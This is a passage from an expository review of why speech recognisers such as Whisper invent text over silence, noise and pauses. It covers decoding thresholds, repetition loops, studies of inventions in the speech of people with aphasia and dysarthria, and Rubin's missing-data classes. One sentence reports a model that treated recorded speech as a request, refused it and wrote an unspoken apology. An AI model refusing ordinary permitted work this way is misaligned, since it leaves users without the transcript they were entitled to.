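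$$\bar{\ell}=\frac{\ln 0.35+\ln 0.98+\ln 0.95+\ln 0.98}{4}=\frac{-1.05-0.02-0.05-0.02}{4}\approx-0.29.$$

This is far above −1, so the program ignores the no-speech probability of 0.9 and keeps the phrase. The decoder gave the whole phrase a probability of only 32%, barely more than the 30% for writing nothing. A reader might still take the average of −0.29 for confidence, since it corresponds to a typical token probability of 75%. The decision that mattered was whether to write at all, and it has only a quarter of the weight in that average.

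The actual code also counts the end token after the phrase. If that token has a probability of 0.95, the average rises to −0.24. OpenAI's *Create transcription*, a reference page for its transcription service, gives a sample response in which an ordinary spoken sentence averages −0.286. Any minimum average high enough to reject the invented phrase would therefore also reject that sentence.

The four-word average falls below −1 only if the probability of "Thank" is below 2%. For an eight-word phrase in which each later word has a probability of 97%, the first word's probability would have to be below about 1 in 2,400. A program that always picks the most probable token will rarely pick one that improbable, so a stock phrase almost always passes once it has begun.

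The check can also fail earlier, because the no-speech probability is often too low. Aparin and colleagues observe both faults in Whisper. Which fault matters more seems to depend on the model. In the previous section's city-noise tests, the override probably caused most of the failures for Whisper small. For large-v3, the no-speech probability was too low on most clips for the override to matter, since about three quarters of the clips kept their text even when the no-speech threshold was applied alone.

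In the original code, random retries gave invented text extra chances to be accepted. If the first text over a silent window had an average log-probability of −1.2, the program tried again, and it could randomly draw a version above −1 and keep it. OpenAI's later change, *Avoid computing higher temperatures on no_speech segments*, skips the retries when the first attempt already indicates silence. At first, it also skipped them when a text had failed only for being repetitive. The final check did not count such a window as silent, so the repeated text could stay in the transcript. OpenAI's *Bugfix* corrected this by also requiring a low average log-probability before skipping the retries. The documentation of Whisper's code on Mintlify still gives 0.6 and −1 as the default thresholds.

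### Recognisers with a blank symbol

CTC recognisers and transducers, which can assign a blank to a slice of the recording, make silence an ordinary output. With CTC, there are often 25 or 50 slices a second, and the program merges identical neighbouring labels and then deletes the blanks. With a dash for the blank, the labels "c c – a – t t" become "cat". For a recording with $S$ slices, the probability of an empty transcript is

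$$P(\text{empty}\mid x)=\prod_{s=1}^{S}P(\text{blank at slice } s\mid x).$$

Because CTC does not use the text so far to predict what comes next, a stray letter over room noise does not make a second letter more likely, whereas in Whisper "Thank" makes "you" more likely. A CTC recogniser also doesn't have to predict when to stop, because its output ends with the recording. This fits the finding that CTC models usually wrote short fragments over noise rather than whole sentences.

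A transducer uses the earlier text, so it has something like a decoder prior. At each slice of the recording, it either writes a token or outputs a blank, which moves it to the next slice. It therefore scores each new token against the blank, using the sound at that point.

Both designs also have to use the blank many times in every training sentence, because even fast speech contains fewer letters than slices. They therefore learn to write nothing even if no training clip is entirely silent. Whisper learned this only from whole windows without speech, and its designers had made those windows rarer in the training data.

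The evidence that a blank symbol keeps a recogniser from inventing text is encouraging but mixed. In the comparison by Borodin and colleagues, the models with a blank produced no text for silence, but one CTC model produced text for all the music clips and one transducer did so for most of them. The blank lets a recogniser output nothing, but the recogniser must still learn which sounds to use it for.

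These models also learned from different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the design. A better test would train two recognisers on the same captions, one with a text-writing decoder and one with CTC. In 2022, Radford and colleagues proposed training a CTC version of Whisper, though their aim was to find the source of its robustness. If that version also wrote text over silence, the captions would be the likelier cause, and if it did not, the decoder would be.

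### Repetition loops

Sometimes the decoder writes the same words over and over. Koenecke and colleagues found such loops in many of Whisper's inventions. In one recording, a speaker describes Cinderella arriving at the ball, and Whisper transcribes the sentence and then starts repeating it. The researchers point out that a loop can leave the original meaning intact, unlike an invented claim about the speaker.

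Loops arise because each new token depends on the text so far. Repetition makes further repetition more probable, since in ordinary text a phrase that has occurred three times in a row will probably occur again. During speech, the sound breaks this pattern by providing evidence for a different word, but silence provides no such evidence. If the decoder gives another "thank you" a probability of 50% after the first one, 80% after the second and 95% after the third, it becomes less likely to leave the loop with each repetition, and it may stop only when it reaches the program's limit of 224 tokens per window.

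The average log-probability cannot detect a loop, because it rises as the repetitions become more predictable. The program therefore also measures how far the text can be compressed. Radford and colleagues report that beam search also reduces looping, but in tests by Barański and colleagues it made invented text more common overall.

Loops can also spread from one window to the next when the decoder receives the previous window's text, as it does by default. The documentation on Mintlify warns of such "failure loops" and advises users to turn the setting off if they occur. Doing so can reduce accuracy, since the earlier text often helps. In tests by Radford and colleagues, providing it lowered the word error rate from 19.4% to 18.1% on interviews with African American speakers, but raised it from 4.6% to 6.2% on clips from a late-night television show.

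The size of the decoder may contribute. Whisper turbo, which wrote far too many repetitions in Zolkepli's test, has four decoder layers, while large-v3 has 32. A small decoder may be worse at tracking its position in the recording. But further training can have an even larger effect. In the worst 5% of cases, the two Malay versions of Whisper wrote at least 55 and 73 times as many repetitions as the clip contained, compared with 18 for turbo. One of the Malay versions is based on large-v2, which has a full-sized decoder.

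### Different text from the same recording

A program that always picks the most probable token should write the same text every time. Whisper's users can request this by setting the temperature, which controls how random the choices are, to zero. At a temperature $\tau$ above zero, the program draws token $i$ with probability

$$P_\tau(i)=\frac{P(i)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j P(j)^{1/\tau}}.$$

In the worked example, "Thank", which begins an invented phrase, has a probability of 0.35, and the end token, which leaves the transcript empty, has a probability of 0.30. At a temperature of 0.2, the program is 2.2 times as likely to draw "Thank" as the end token. At a temperature of 1, it is only 1.2 times as likely.

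The hosted service can still draw at random when the temperature is set to zero because, according to OpenAI, it raises the temperature automatically when the log-probabilities are too low. Text written with little evidence is more likely to trigger this increase than a clear sentence, so randomness enters mostly where the transcript is already doubtful. This may explain why Koenecke and colleagues got different inventions from two runs a few weeks apart, since they had left every setting except the language at its default. OpenAI may also have changed the hosted model between the runs.

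Small differences in arithmetic can have the same effect even without random draws. On graphics processors, Whisper's code uses 16-bit numbers by default, which require a good deal of rounding. The result of a long sum can then depend on the order in which the processor adds the terms, and that order can change with the hardware or the number of recordings processed at once. The resulting differences hardly matter when one token has a probability of 0.98, but they can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens, and every later token then continues a different text. Near-ties are probably more common where the sound gives no reason to prefer one word to another.

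Koenecke and colleagues used this instability to find invented text. They ran each recording twice, looked for transcripts that differed by several tokens and contained more text than the speaker had said, and checked those by hand. The method works well for long, rambling inventions, but it would miss the "Thank you for watching" in the worked example, which passes every check on the first attempt and can come out the same in both runs.

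## Pauses in the speech of people with aphasia

Aphasia is a language disorder that results from brain injury, commonly a stroke. People with aphasia often pause for a long time between words. They may search for a word for several seconds, or break off without finding it. Koenecke and colleagues chose such speech to test whether the text Whisper invents affects some speakers more than others.

### Inventions in recorded interviews

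The recordings come from AphasiaBank, a collection of interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group who do not. Interviewers ask everyone to talk about their lives, retell a fairy tale or describe a series of pictures, and human transcribers write down the answers. Koenecke's team took nearly 40 hours of English speech from 437 people and cut it into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each. The 5,335 segments from people with aphasia were longer on average than the control segments (15.5 seconds against 7.8) but contained fewer words (12 against 16).

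The team ran every segment through OpenAI's hosted Whisper twice in the spring of 2023. They compared the two transcripts, checked suspicious ones by hand, and confirmed invented text for 187 segments, or 1.4%. Whisper invented text in both runs for 125 of these segments and in only one run for the other 62, for a total of 312 transcripts with inventions. A single run would have produced invented text for about 1.2% of segments.

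Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. If Whisper treated both groups alike, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.019). That p-value matches an ordinary comparison of two proportions, which treats every segment as independent. But each participant contributed about 30 segments, and if a few people account for many of the inventions, the evidence is weaker than it looks. The gap remained when the team compared only speakers of similar age, gender, race and education, at 1.8% against 1.2% (p = 0.044).

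### What the invented sentences contained

Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the 312 transcripts harmful in at least one of three ways. In 19%, Whisper added violence, sexual innuendo or a stereotype. After one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, for example, it added somebody who "killed a number of people". In 13%, Whisper made up a name, a relationship or a health condition. After one man said that his wife had made him a doctor's appointment, Whisper added a remark about somebody's handicap.

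The researchers call the remaining kind of harm false authority, and they found it in 8% of the transcripts. It covers text that sounds like a video presenter, thanks an audience or directs the reader to a website. When a speaker described a ball landing in a father's lap, Whisper's transcript included a referral to the website of FEMA, the US disaster agency. Many of the inventions outside these categories of harm were the same words repeated over and over.

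The harm an invented sentence does depends on who reads it. A stray "thank you for watching" in private notes is only a nuisance. Koenecke and colleagues worry more about courtrooms, recorded prison calls and automated job interviews, where a reader may hold the speaker responsible for the words. Harmful text appeared in roughly one in 220 of the transcripts the team collected. At that rate, it would not be rare in an hour-long interview, even though any one sentence is unlikely to contain it.

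### What the comparison of two runs could miss

The search missed identical inventions, so the 312 transcripts probably include too few stock phrases. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up more than a third of Whisper's outputs on audio without speech in the large test by Barański and colleagues, but all forms of false authority together account for only 8% of the transcripts here. The 38% therefore describes only the inventions that the method could find, and the share among all inventions may differ.

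The transcript also had to be longer than the speech, so a segment didn't count if Whisper dropped ten spoken words and invented eight. The researchers left out text in other languages because they would have needed extra help to decide whether it was invented. The true rate in spring 2023 was probably above 1.4%.

The timing of the runs may have affected the comparison of the groups. The two runs were five days apart for speakers with aphasia but about a month apart for the control group. If OpenAI changed its hosted model during April, the control group's transcripts would have differed more between runs, and the search would have caught more of the invented text in them. In that case, the true gap between the groups was larger than half a percentage point.

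In December 2023, the team ran the 187 segments again, and Whisper invented text for only 12 of them, nine from speakers with aphasia and three from the control group. Some decrease was expected because the team had chosen these segments for their earlier failures. But the spring runs had produced invented text for an average of 83% of them, so the drop to 6% suggests a real improvement, probably from an update that OpenAI released in late November. A random sample of 250 segments from the whole collection contained one new invention, but that sample is too small to show whether the overall rate had fallen.

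The researchers also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and found no comparable inventions. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But the test favours the other companies, because it uses only segments on which Whisper had failed. A service that invented text as often as Whisper, on 1.4% of all segments, but whose errors were unrelated to Whisper's, would have about a 7% chance of inventing nothing in these 187. The absence of inventions from one service is therefore weak evidence, although their absence from all five makes it unlikely that every one of them invented text as often as Whisper. A fair comparison would search every service's transcripts of all 13,140 segments.

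### Six services in October 2023

The same five researchers later published a broader comparison, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which tested Whisper and the same five competitors on AphasiaBank. They collected the transcripts in October 2023, so the results describe software that is now three years old. This time they joined everything a participant said between two turns by the interviewer into one segment. That gave 4,342 segments from 321 people with aphasia, averaging 39 seconds and 27 words, and 1,843 segments from 216 people in the control group, averaging 71 seconds and 100 words.

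Every service was less accurate for speakers with aphasia, with word error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher than for the control group. Rev AI did best, with a rate of 12% for speakers with aphasia and 6% for the control group. Microsoft had one of the highest rates, at 17% and 9%. Error rates also varied widely among people with aphasia. Across the six services, the word error rate was 13% for fluent speakers, who produce whole sentences but may use wrong words or sounds, and 21% for non-fluent speakers, who struggle to produce words at all. It ranged from 12% for anomic aphasia, the mildest type, to 31% for global aphasia, the most severe. Whisper ranked third of the six on anomic aphasia and last on global aphasia.

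In a sample matched for word count, background noise and the speakers' characteristics, the gap between the groups shrinks to between one and five points. Part of the original gap may reflect how much people said in each segment. But the matching removed most of the hardest recordings. Only 10 of the 97 segments from people with global aphasia remained, so the smaller gap does not apply to them.

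Long pauses made Microsoft's Azure service omit speech rather than invent it. With its default settings, Azure treated a long silence as the end of the recording and stopped transcribing, so everything the person said after the pause was lost. Its word error rate was 79%. The team switched to a continuous mode, which continues through silence, and the rate fell to a level comparable with the other services. Google's default model often returned an empty transcript and had an error rate of 57%, so the team replaced it with Google's newer Chirp model. Even Chirp returned nothing for 113 recordings, compared with 12 for Whisper. Counting only inventions makes a service that returns empty transcripts look better than it is, because an empty transcript cannot contain invented text.

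Mei's team used several measures of text similarity to pick out the 1,198 transcripts that differed most from what the speaker had said, then checked them by hand for inventions. They confirmed inventions in 56 transcripts, all produced by Whisper and 53 of them from speakers with aphasia. This is 0.9% of Whisper's transcripts, which the researchers call a lower bound. In 35, Whisper had written text in another language. Another 16 contained video captions or website text, four contained repeated phrases, and two continued the speaker's sentence in a plausible way.

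The two studies mostly counted different things, though this rate looks close to the 1.4% from the spring. The earlier count excluded other languages, which make up most of the later count. The later search could also find stock phrases that recur word for word, because it did not depend on differences between runs.

The imbalance of 53 to 3 probably exaggerates the gap between the groups, because the search was more likely to find inventions in short segments. Four invented words add 15 percentage points to the word error rate of a 27-word segment but only four to that of a 100-word segment. Control segments were typically longer, so a control transcript containing an invention was less likely to be among the 1,198 that somebody read.

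Mei and colleagues cite reporting by Garance Burke and Hilke Schellmann of the Associated Press on a medical transcription tool that the company Nabla built on Whisper. Doctors had used the tool for more than seven million patient visits. People with aphasia need medical care after a stroke, and they may find it harder than other patients to correct a record in writing.

### How much do pauses explain?

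Koenecke and colleagues suspect that long pauses cause invented text because the decoder then works from background noise instead of speech. To test this, they used a voice activity detector to measure the percentage of each segment in which it found no voice or only a very weak one. This averaged 41% for speakers with aphasia and 15% for the control group, so the group that pauses more also receives more invented text.

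The evidence that pauses cause the inventions is much weaker when segments are compared within each group. Among speakers with aphasia, the non-vocal share was 42.4% in segments with inventions and 40.6% in the rest. In the control group, it was 16.2% and 15.4%. If pauses were the main cause, segments with inventions should contain noticeably more silence than the others, but the differences are under two percentage points.

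The team also fitted a logistic regression, a model that estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of an invention while holding the others constant. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. In the model, the coefficient for non-vocal share is 0.951, so a rise of 26 percentage points, the gap between the groups, multiplies the odds by

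$$e^{0.951\times 0.26}\approx 1.28.$$

Each extra word multiplies the odds by about 1.06, perhaps because a longer text gives the decoder more to continue. Speakers with aphasia say about four fewer words per segment, which lowers their odds. The table applies the model to the average differences between the groups.

| Typical aphasia segment compared with a control segment | Odds of an invention multiplied by | 95% confidence interval |
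|---|---|---|
| 26 points more non-vocal time | 1.28 | 1.02 to 1.60 |
| Four fewer words | 0.80 | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| Speaker has aphasia | 1.44 | 0.97 to 2.16 |

The longer pauses and the smaller number of words almost cancel out, since 1.28 × 0.80 is about 1.02. The remaining effect, that of aphasia itself, is significant only at the 10% level. It includes everything about the speech of people with aphasia that the model leaves out, such as broken-off words, wrong sounds and unfinished sentences.

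The result for pauses also depends on how the team measured them. In four of six alternative models, they measured non-vocal time in seconds instead of as a share, and more non-vocal time was associated with significantly more inventions. In the other two, they used the share, which had no significant effect.

The most informative test compares segments with similar pauses. The team matched 2,352 segments from the two groups on non-vocal share, speaking speed and the speakers' characteristics. The gap grew after matching, whereas it should have disappeared if pauses explained it. Speakers with aphasia had about three times the rate of the control group (p = 0.0038). The paper gives the rates as 0.02% and 0.006%, but these would amount to less than one segment, so the figures are presumably proportions, equal to 2% and 0.6%.

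The regression by Mei and colleagues also supports this conclusion. The same 26-point rise in non-vocal share multiplies the odds of an invention by 1.7, and having aphasia multiplies them by 4.5. The second figure is uncertain because it depends on only three inventions in the control group. The estimates for different types of aphasia, though based on very few cases, also fit the pause explanation poorly. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently, yet their odds of an invention were about 13 times those of the control group, compared with 8 times for people with Broca's aphasia, a non-fluent type.

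Experiments that change the recording are better evidence of cause. In February 2024, Mei's team made seven altered versions of each of 241 recordings and ran these and the originals through Whisper. They found inventions in 150 of the 1,928 transcripts. Adding ten seconds of silence at the beginning did not significantly increase inventions, and neither did adding one second of white noise at the beginning or in the middle. Loud noise throughout the recording did increase them, and so did cutting the recording off mid-sentence. After such a cut, Whisper often added one or two words that seemed to be predictions of what came next. People with aphasia often break off mid-sentence too, which might explain some of the gap that pauses don't.

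Barański's team, by contrast, found that adding silence to speech made invented text much more common. Both results can be right, because that team also put silence after the speech and reported that its position matters as well as its length. The share of non-vocal time does not capture position. Ten half-second hesitations and one five-second silence at the end give the same figure, but by the final silence a decoder has probably transcribed all the spoken words and has only its own text to continue. Neither team put a long silence in the middle of a sentence, where people with aphasia often search for a word. A voice activity detector also cannot show whether the speaker had a word in mind during the pause, which affects whether the gap counts as missing data.

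Pauses probably add to the risk, but they explain only part of the gap between the groups. A developer who tested Whisper only on longer silences would miss much of the problem for speakers with aphasia.

### Newer models and other speech disorders

Later versions of Whisper do better on the AphasiaBank recordings but still produce repeated text. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a version that transcribes hesitations and repetitions as spoken. On the recordings that Koenecke's team had examined, it produced no harmful inventions but fell into repetition loops on ten. The developers removed the loops by deleting every token shorter than a twentieth of a second, since nobody can say a word that fast. The test again used recordings on which an older model had failed, and OpenAI's update had already fixed most of those failures.

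A voice activity detector does not remove the problem entirely either. *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks* used Whisper large-v3 with such a detector to transcribe people describing a picture for a neuropsychological assessment. The transcripts still had to be corrected for speech that Whisper had detected in background chatter and for occasional loops, such as "the boy" written four times in a row, which could be mistaken for a symptom in this kind of assessment.

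Most tests of newer models concern dysarthria, in which damage to the nervous system weakens control of the muscles used for speaking. The speaker's language may be intact, but the sounds are slurred or slow. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, September 2025) tested eight commercial systems on recordings of eight people with cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Several systems had error rates of 1% to 2% for mild dysarthria, but every system's error rate exceeded 51% for severe dysarthria.

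On the 284 severely affected recordings, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote fluent text in the wrong language 38 times, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini did so 54 times. Google's Gemini models rarely changed language but had other faults. Gemini 2.5 Flash once wrote about 4,019 words for an eight-word sentence. Whisper is therefore not the only model that produces loops and text in other languages.

Some of this text is not strictly invented, because it has some basis in the recording, unlike a sentence added over a pause. When one speaker said "Usually minus several buttons", GPT-4o wrote "Lygau mae sawl bacyns", which looks like Welsh. "Sawl" and "bacyns" resemble the sounds of "several" and "buttons", so the model seems to have misrecognized the speech and written the sounds as words of another language.

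A short instruction to transcribe the English speech word for word reduced the wrong-language transcripts to 11 or fewer for each OpenAI model. A longer version also told the model to follow the sound of unclear words and not guess. This addition made almost no difference. GPT-4o Mini's error rate on severe dysarthria was 55.3% with it and 55.0% without it.

Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent test in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*. They tested ten models, each combining a large language model with audio input, on 11,218 recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. They counted a transcript as a hallucination if its word error rate was above 100%. Without added instructions, the hallucination rate ranged from 2.6% for Mistral's Voxtral Small to 27.9% for NVIDIA's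 Audio Flamingo 3.

The rule is too crude to measure invention. Audio Flamingo 3 scored badly mainly because it introduced its transcripts with a phrase such as "The spoken content of the audio is", and its rate fell to 2.9% once the researchers gave it instructions. The rule also counts a two-word command transcribed as three wrong words as invention, even if all three sound like the original. But it would miss the Cinderella segment, which had an error rate of 67%.

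The changes within a model are more revealing. Moure and colleagues gave the models a description of the speaker's condition to help them recognise unclear words. With the description, Voxtral Small's rate rose from 2.6% to 8.3%. Some models wrote repetitions that matched the speech problems in the description. Google's Gemma-4-12B often treated the recorded words as a request and refused it, so the transcript contained an apology that nobody had spoken.

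People who stutter may also be at risk, since their speech includes blocks, which *Lost in Transcription* (2024) describes as silent periods that interrupt a word. No one seems to have published a rate of invented text for stuttered speech, so it is unknown whether blocks have the same effect as longer pauses. There are no public figures on aphasia for GPT-Transcribe, OpenAI's replacement for Whisper.

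### Cleaned-up transcripts

All these studies compare a machine's text with a correct transcript, but people disagree about what a correct transcript should contain. Mei and colleagues showed members of a Boston University support group for people with aphasia several versions of a sentence in which the speaker had stumbled over "he", said "um" and started again. All six who answered chose the most heavily edited version, "He wanted to, they were having a ball", because it best reflected what they would have meant. Some added that a literal transcript could help people in speech therapy follow their progress.

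Researchers who study stuttering face the same choice. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) distinguishes a verbatim transcript, which keeps every repetition, from an intended one, which leaves them out. A therapist may need the verbatim transcript to see which sounds cause trouble, while other readers may prefer the intended one. Of the recent conference papers that the paper reviews, only one evaluated both kinds.

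Speakers who prefer edited text may still object to invented text. When Mei's team showed participants examples of text Whisper had invented, all said they were concerned. Finishing a broken-off sentence requires guessing what the person meant, which removing a repeated word does not. Moure and colleagues warn that a model that makes speech more fluent may change its meaning, especially in communication aids, where the listener may hear only the model's version.

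## Whether Rubin's categories explain which inputs trigger invention

Pauses explain only part of the invented text in recordings of people with aphasia, so the reason for a gap may matter as well as its length. In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst can ignore the missingness mechanism, the process that determines which values go unrecorded. Textbooks now teach three classes of mechanism that grew out of his paper. He had data tables in mind, but the definitions apply to any record with gaps, including a recording with inaudible words.

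### Three classes of missing data

Let $Y$ be the complete list of values, recorded or not, and let $M$ be a list of the same length with a 1 for each missing value and a 0 for each observed one. A particular pattern of gaps, $m$, splits the values $y$ into an observed part, $y_{\text{obs}}$, and a missing part, $y_{\text{mis}}$. The symbol $\phi$ stands for unknown features of the mechanism, such as how often a network drops a packet of sound.

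- Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the probability of the pattern does not depend on any of the values: $P_\phi(m\mid y)=P_\phi(m\mid y')$ for all $y$ and $y'$.
- Data are missing at random (MAR) if that probability may depend on the observed values but not on the missing ones: $P_\phi(m\mid y_{\text{obs}},y_{\text{mis}})=P_\phi(m\mid y_{\text{obs}},y'_{\text{mis}})$ for all $y_{\text{mis}}$ and $y'_{\text{mis}}$.
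- Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if the probability depends on the missing values even when the observed ones are fixed.

Mohan and Pearl (2019), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, illustrate all three categories with a school that asks its students for their weight. If some students lose the questionnaire, the missing weights are MCAR. If teenagers of a certain age refuse to answer out of rebellion, the weights are MAR, because the school has everyone's age on file. If obese students withhold their weight out of embarrassment, the weights are MNAR. The name "missing at random" misleads many people, since the chance that a weight is missing can vary greatly with age.

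Each class has a counterpart in audio. An internet call loses words completely at random if the network drops packets regardless of their content. In a room with a noisy fan, more words disappear when the fan runs fast. The lost words are MAR if the recording includes the fan's level and if, at any given level, every word is equally likely to disappear. The second condition will rarely hold exactly, because the fan drowns out soft words more easily than loud ones.

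A word that is inaudible because it was hard to say is missing not at random (MNAR). For example, a speaker with aphasia may pronounce "dog" clearly but mumble "veterinarian". The decoder prior favors common words, but the words this speaker mumbles are mostly rare.

### When the reason for the gaps can be ignored

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate $\theta$, which describes the values themselves, such as the share of patients who would answer yes to a question. The likelihood of what the analyst has, the observed values plus the pattern of gaps, is a sum over everything the missing values could have been. Under MAR, the probability of the pattern is the same in every term, so it moves outside the sum:

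$$\sum_{y_{\text{mis}}} f_\theta(y_{\text{obs}},y_{\text{mis}})\,P_\phi(m\mid y_{\text{obs}},y_{\text{mis}})
= P_\phi(m\mid y_{\text{obs}})\sum_{y_{\text{mis}}} f_\theta(y_{\text{obs}},y_{\text{mis}}).$$

The first factor on the right contains only $\phi$ and the second contains only $\theta$, so the analyst can compare values of $\theta$ using the second factor alone, without modeling how the gaps arose.

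Rubin also required $\theta$ and $\phi$ to be distinct, meaning that the value of one does not restrict the value of the other. If an analyst knew that the share of answers the network drops was always exactly half the share of yes answers, the number of gaps would be evidence about $\theta$, and ignoring the mechanism would discard that evidence.

Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, warn that practitioners may misread "ignorable" to mean they can forget that some data are missing. In the school example, an analyst who ignores the mechanism must still use the students' ages, because if older students are heavier and refuse to answer more often, the average of the reported weights will be too low.

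They also found that statisticians had been using the name MAR for two different conditions. Rubin's original definition, which they call realised MAR, concerns only the pattern of gaps that occurred and the values that were observed. Most later authors use a stronger condition, everywhere MAR, which must hold for every pattern and every set of values that could have occurred. Several of these authors cited Rubin's paper for the stronger definition, which it does not contain.

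This difference led to a dispute in print between the statisticians Daniel Heitjan and Peter Diggle. Heitjan described a study in which the chance of recording a measurement depended on the measurement itself, but nothing happened to go missing. He called the data MAR, and Diggle replied that they were not. Each was right under one definition, because the data were realised MAR, as any complete data set is, but not everywhere MAR. Realised MAR is enough to compare values of $\theta$ on the data in hand. Seaman and colleagues rely on everywhere MAR for standard errors and confidence intervals, which concern what would happen in repeated samples.

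### Patients whose answers are inaudible

Suppose a clinic phones 100 patients, asks whether they have trouble speaking, and records the calls. Fifty say yes and 50 say no. People who have trouble speaking tend to speak faintly, so 40% of the yes answers and 10% of the no answers are inaudible. That leaves 30 yes and 45 no answers that are audible.

Of the audible answers, 40% are yes. An analyst who fills the 25 gaps in the same proportion adds 10 yes answers and reports 40 in total, although the truth is 50. The inaudible answers are quite different from the audible ones:

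$$P(\text{yes}\mid\text{inaudible})=\frac{0.5\times0.4}{0.5\times0.4+0.5\times0.1}=0.8.$$

Multiple imputation does not help here, since its totals would cluster around 40. A program that always picks the most likely answer, as Whisper normally does with tokens, would do even worse, filling all 25 gaps with "no" and reporting 30.

The table compares this case with two others in which 50 of the 100 patients would also say yes. In the MCAR case, the network loses 20% of all answers. In the MAR case, the clinic knows whether each patient is in a noisy room or a quiet one. Of the 50 patients in noisy rooms, 35 would say yes, and 40% of the 50 answers are inaudible. Of the 50 in quiet rooms, 15 would say yes, and every answer is audible.

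| Mechanism | Audible yes | Audible no | Inaudible | Total yes after filling from all audible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAR | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| MAR | 36 | 44 | 20 | 45 |
| MNAR | 30 | 45 | 25 | 40 |

The error in the MAR case is easy to correct. All 20 inaudible answers come from noisy rooms, where 70% of the audible answers are yes, so filling them in from those rooms alone adds 14 yes answers and gives the correct total of 50. The clinic can't correct the MNAR case without more information, which it could get, for example, by visiting a few of the patients whose answers were inaudible and asking again.

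The clinic cannot tell from its recordings which case it is in. A different group of 100 patients, of whom only 40 would say yes, could produce the same 30 audible yes answers, 45 audible no answers and 25 gaps if the network lost a quarter of all answers at random. Filling the gaps from the audible answers would be correct for this group but wrong for the first, and no statistical test can tell the two cases apart because their data are identical. Without an assumption about the gaps, the clinic knows only that between 30 and 55 patients would say yes.

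For this reason, Mohan and Pearl describe Rubin's version of MAR as untestable. They propose a stricter version, with some testable consequences, in which gaps may depend only on variables that are complete for everyone, such as the type of room. If the clinic also asked about headaches, and patients who audibly reported headaches were more often inaudible on the first question than other patients in the same type of room, the stricter version would be false. But passing this test would not show that inaudibility is unrelated to the lost answer, and the test is possible only when more than one question has missing answers.

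Rubin's advice was to "explicitly consider the process that causes missing data far more often". For audio, engineers can do part of this by logging dropped packets and measuring background noise, but a recording gives no direct measure of how hard a word was to say.

### A masked word and a word nobody spoke

Rubin's three categories all assume that the missing value exists, which is true of a word covered by a cough but not of a structural absence such as the silence of an empty room. Human listeners also fill gaps in speech without noticing it.

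In *Perceptual Restoration of Missing Speech Sounds* (1970), the psychologist Richard Warren replaced 120 milliseconds of a recorded sentence with a cough of the same length. This removed the first "s" in "legislatures" and parts of the neighboring sounds. Of 20 students, 19 reported that no speech sound was missing, and the other identified the wrong sound as missing. None could say exactly where the cough had occurred. When Warren used a tone instead, all 20 listeners in another group reported that the sentence was intact. Psychologists call this illusion phonemic restoration.

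When Warren left the gap silent, by contrast, listeners located it correctly and did not hear the missing "s". One reason he gives is that a cough can come from anywhere, whereas silence in a sentence normally comes from the speaker.

A larger experiment the following year weakened the contrast. In *Speech perception and phonemic restorations*, Warren and Obusek played versions of the sentence four times to each of nine groups of 20 students. On first hearing, 65% of the students who heard a silent gap judged that the gap had not replaced any speech sound, and 95% of those who heard a cough judged the same of the cough. For silence, the figure fell to 35% on the second hearing and 30% by the fourth. For the cough, it was again 95% on the fourth.

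Over all four hearings, the students who heard a silent gap both located it and recognized that a sound was missing in 24 of 80 responses. The groups that heard a cough, tone or buzz in place of speech did both in only 1 of 560. Some of the 65% may have taken the gap for a brief natural pause without hearing an "s".

Later research suggests that listeners restore a sound when the interruption could have hidden it. *Perceptual restoration of locally time-reversed speech* summarizes earlier findings that the noise must be at least as loud as the speech it replaces and overlap it in pitch and timing. Listeners restore a hissing consonant such as "s" better when hissing noise replaces it than when a pure tone does. *Effects of Stimulus Complexity on the Phonemic Restoration Effect* likewise describes restoration as inferring speech through a sound that could plausibly have masked it. *Perceptual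 restoration of masked speech in human cortex* reports direct brain recordings in which the auditory cortex responded as if the missing sound were present. Earlier activity in the left frontal cortex predicted which word the listener would report.

Listeners therefore seem to use two kinds of evidence, about which word fits and about whether the interruption could have covered a word. Whisper uses the second kind much less. In tests by Barański and colleagues, adding silence to speech led to invented text almost as often as adding sounds did. The comparison with listeners is loose because these additions lasted seconds rather than a tenth of a second, and came before or after the speech rather than interrupting it.

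Rubin's notation can represent a recording of an empty room in two ways, and his classes are irrelevant under both. If $Y$ contains only words, the room contributes no entry to $Y$, so there is no gap to classify. If "nobody spoke" is a possible value of $Y$, the recording shows that value clearly and nothing is missing. A complete data set automatically satisfies realised MAR, so silence would then count as a harmless case. But Whisper often writes words over room tone, replacing an observed value instead of filling in a missing one.

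It is harder to classify a pause in which a man with aphasia searches for a word and gives up. In a record of what he meant, rather than what he said, the word is missing not at random (MNAR), since it is absent because he could not find it.

### Half-heard words as coarse data

Many words are only partly audible. *Lasting effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on language processing* gives the example of noise followed by "-ask", which a listener may hear as "mask" or "task" depending on what they expect. Rubin's notation allows only 0 or 1, so the analyst must call such a word either observed or missing.

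Heitjan and Rubin proposed a more general framework in 1991, the theory of coarse data, which *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (Jaeger, 2011) sets out in detail. In this theory, each observation is a set of possible true values. A clearly heard word is a set with one member, the half-heard word is the set {mask, task}, and a completely lost word is the set of all words.

The counterpart of MAR is "coarsened at random". An observation $U$ meets the condition if it is equally likely whichever of its members is true:

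$$P(\text{observe }U\mid x)\ \text{is the same for every } x \text{ in } U.$$

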